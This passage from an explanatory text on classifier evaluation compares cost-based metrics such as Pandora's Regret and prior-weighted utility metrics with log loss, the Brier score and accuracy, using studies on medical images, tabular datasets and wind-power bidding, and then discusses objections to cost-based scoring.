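Flores, Deshpande and colleagues tested whether choosing models by Pandora's Regret would save money in diagnosis. They took 597 pretrained image models, trained only a final linear layer on each for one pass through the data, and tested them on photographs of seven kinds of skin lesion and retinal scans showing four conditions. For each class they estimated the cost of a US medical work-up, from $75.15 for a specialist visit to $383.77 for suspected melanoma. They then simulated testing in the best order for every image and ranked the models by average cost.

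The table shows the Kendall correlation between that ranking and the ranking under each score. A correlation of 0.86 means that the two rankings order about 93% of model pairs the same way.

| Test | Pandora's Regret | Log loss | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, estimated medical costs | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Retina, estimated medical costs | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
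| Skin, random confidence | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Retina, random confidence | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Skin, altered competitors | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Retina, altered competitors | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

With unaltered forecasts, Pandora's Regret beat log loss by only 0.02 on each dataset. The gaps were statistically reliable, but a team that used log loss would have chosen nearly the same models. Accuracy and macro-F1 were clearly worse on skin images and slightly worse on retinal scans.

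The larger differences come from two stress tests. In the first, the researchers gave each model's forecasts a random temperature. Log loss did worse than accuracy on retinal scans, because it penalises overconfidence more heavily than a search does. In the second, they changed only how the remaining probability was divided among the competing classes. Log loss ignores that division by construction, so its correlation of 0.19 on skin images shows a possible result rather than a typical one. The results with unaltered forecasts suggest that these models' probabilities for the competing classes rarely differed enough to matter.

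The main comparison leaves out the Brier score, the obvious alternative because it also depends on how probability is split among the competitors. It favors an even split, which could make it better or worse than log loss here. The people who proposed the new score also designed the test, built the cost table and chose the two datasets, and the simulated search uses the same model of testing as the score. An independent comparison on real diagnostic records that includes the Brier score would be much stronger evidence.

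### Averaging over plausible costs

Schneider and colleagues propose a more general method called prior-weighted utility metrics. The evaluator chooses a type of decision and a distribution of plausible penalties for errors, then averages the loss over that distribution. For yes-or-no decisions, they use a distribution of thresholds that peaks at 0.1. Its middle 90% runs from 0.033 to 0.364, and over that range a miss is about 1.7 to 29 times as bad as a false alarm.

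The first comparison covered ten two-class models on five small public datasets, with training and testing repeated 100 times. The table gives the median Kendall correlation between each metric's ranking of the models and their ranking by realised loss.

| Dataset | Schneider and colleagues' metric | Log loss | Brier score | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
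| Heart disease | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Ionosphere | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Mushroom | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Sonar | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Their metric had the highest correlation on all five datasets, 0.07 to 0.09 above the best of log loss, the Brier score and accuracy. It had an advantage because the researchers drew the test costs from the same distribution that the metric uses. When they moved the peak of the test distribution to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the metric's correlation fell somewhat but stayed among the highest.

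The multiclass results are less favourable to the new metric. Five models on five datasets, including iris flowers, wines and handwritten digits, decided separately whether to flag each class. The new metric and the Brier score had the strongest correlations with realised loss. A team with several classes and only a vague idea of its costs would therefore have lost little by using the Brier score.

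Three case studies used real financial payoffs. In credit approval, each customer had a separate threshold, because a default cost the lender 75% of the credit line and refusing credit meant losing the profit from that customer. The new metric for yes-or-no decisions matched the lenders' payoffs best, although the thresholds it assumed were far from the real ones in one of the two datasets. In peer-to-peer lending, a metric designed for picking a limited number of cases came second.

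In the third and hardest case, a wind farm operator must offer electricity a day ahead and pays a penalty if the farm produces more or less than promised, so the operator may prefer not to bid when the forecast is uncertain. This is regression with abstention, not classification. Schneider and colleagues trained models on data from June to November 2024 and ranked them by their payoff in December. Log loss had a median correlation of −0.16 with that ranking, and mean squared error had 0.09. Their two new metrics shared the best median, 0.16, but the middle 90% of results ran from −0.16 to 0.38 for one and from −0.11 to 0.42 for the other.

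None of the metrics reliably predicted which models would earn more, because their ranges all included zero. Schneider and colleagues' metrics were the most stable of the group, as they claim. A cost-based score is only as good as its description of the decision, and market prices changed the payoff of every bid. When past prices or costs are available, replaying the decisions with the real payoffs is better than using any general metric.

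### Objections to cost-based scores

The most common objection to this method is that the costs are unknown or disputed, but an evaluator can often choose between classifiers anyway by finding the break-even cost, as with w = 1.2 above. If all the costs that people seriously defend are on one side of it, the disagreement doesn't affect the choice. If they are on both sides, the choice depends on a disagreement about values that an accuracy table would have hidden. No dataset can settle how many needless biopsies are as bad as one missed melanoma, for example, because that is partly a question of values. Accuracy and the other standard scores have costs built in too, so using them instead doesn't avoid the problem.

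A second objection is that a single cost table can't represent both a cautious patient and one who fears surgery more than the disease. This is a good reason to give users probabilities instead of labels, and to score those probabilities over a range of costs. As the range widens, the argument for a special score weakens, and the multiclass results above suggest that the Brier score does almost as well.

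Developers can also invent costs that favour their own model. If the model makes few false alarms, they can pick a table that gives false alarms a high cost. In the example above, Classifier 1 wins at w = 1 and Classifier 4 at w = 2, and a reader who saw only one of these results wouldn't know how close the choice was. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that a strategically chosen distribution of costs can favour certain models without users noticing. They recommend choosing the distribution from knowledge of the application, never tuning it on the data, and repeating the comparison with the distribution's peak moved by about half. An evaluator can also publish the cost table before scoring any model, and release the forecasts so that others can apply their own costs.

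This approach is harder to apply to leaderboards, which need one number even though their users rarely face the same decision. Averaging over several decisions gives one number but hides how much each decision contributed. Schneider and colleagues recommend keeping log loss, the Brier score and calibration error, and reporting cost-based metrics for at least two kinds of decision next to them, with the assumed costs stated. A leaderboard could rank models by a proper score and show the cost-based results in extra columns.

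The simple metrics that this literature criticises can also be appropriate. If a deployed system uses one fixed threshold, the evaluator should score it at that threshold, even if another would be better. For example, if a mail program moves a message to the spam folder whenever its spam probability exceeds 0.9, the evaluator should count its errors at 0.9. Likewise, accuracy is the right metric where the assumptions described earlier hold. In the example with w = 5, Classifier 4 is the best of the three if the software shows the most probable class, and Classifier 2 is the best if the software chooses the lowest-cost action, so the evaluator has to find out which the software will do before choosing a classifier.

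Like accuracy, expected cost under a single cost table is not strictly proper, so it can't separate two classifiers that lead to the same actions, even if their probabilities differ. That difference can matter if the costs change later. A team that expects its costs to change should also compare classifiers on log loss or the Brier score, and prefer the one with the better probabilities when their expected costs are close.
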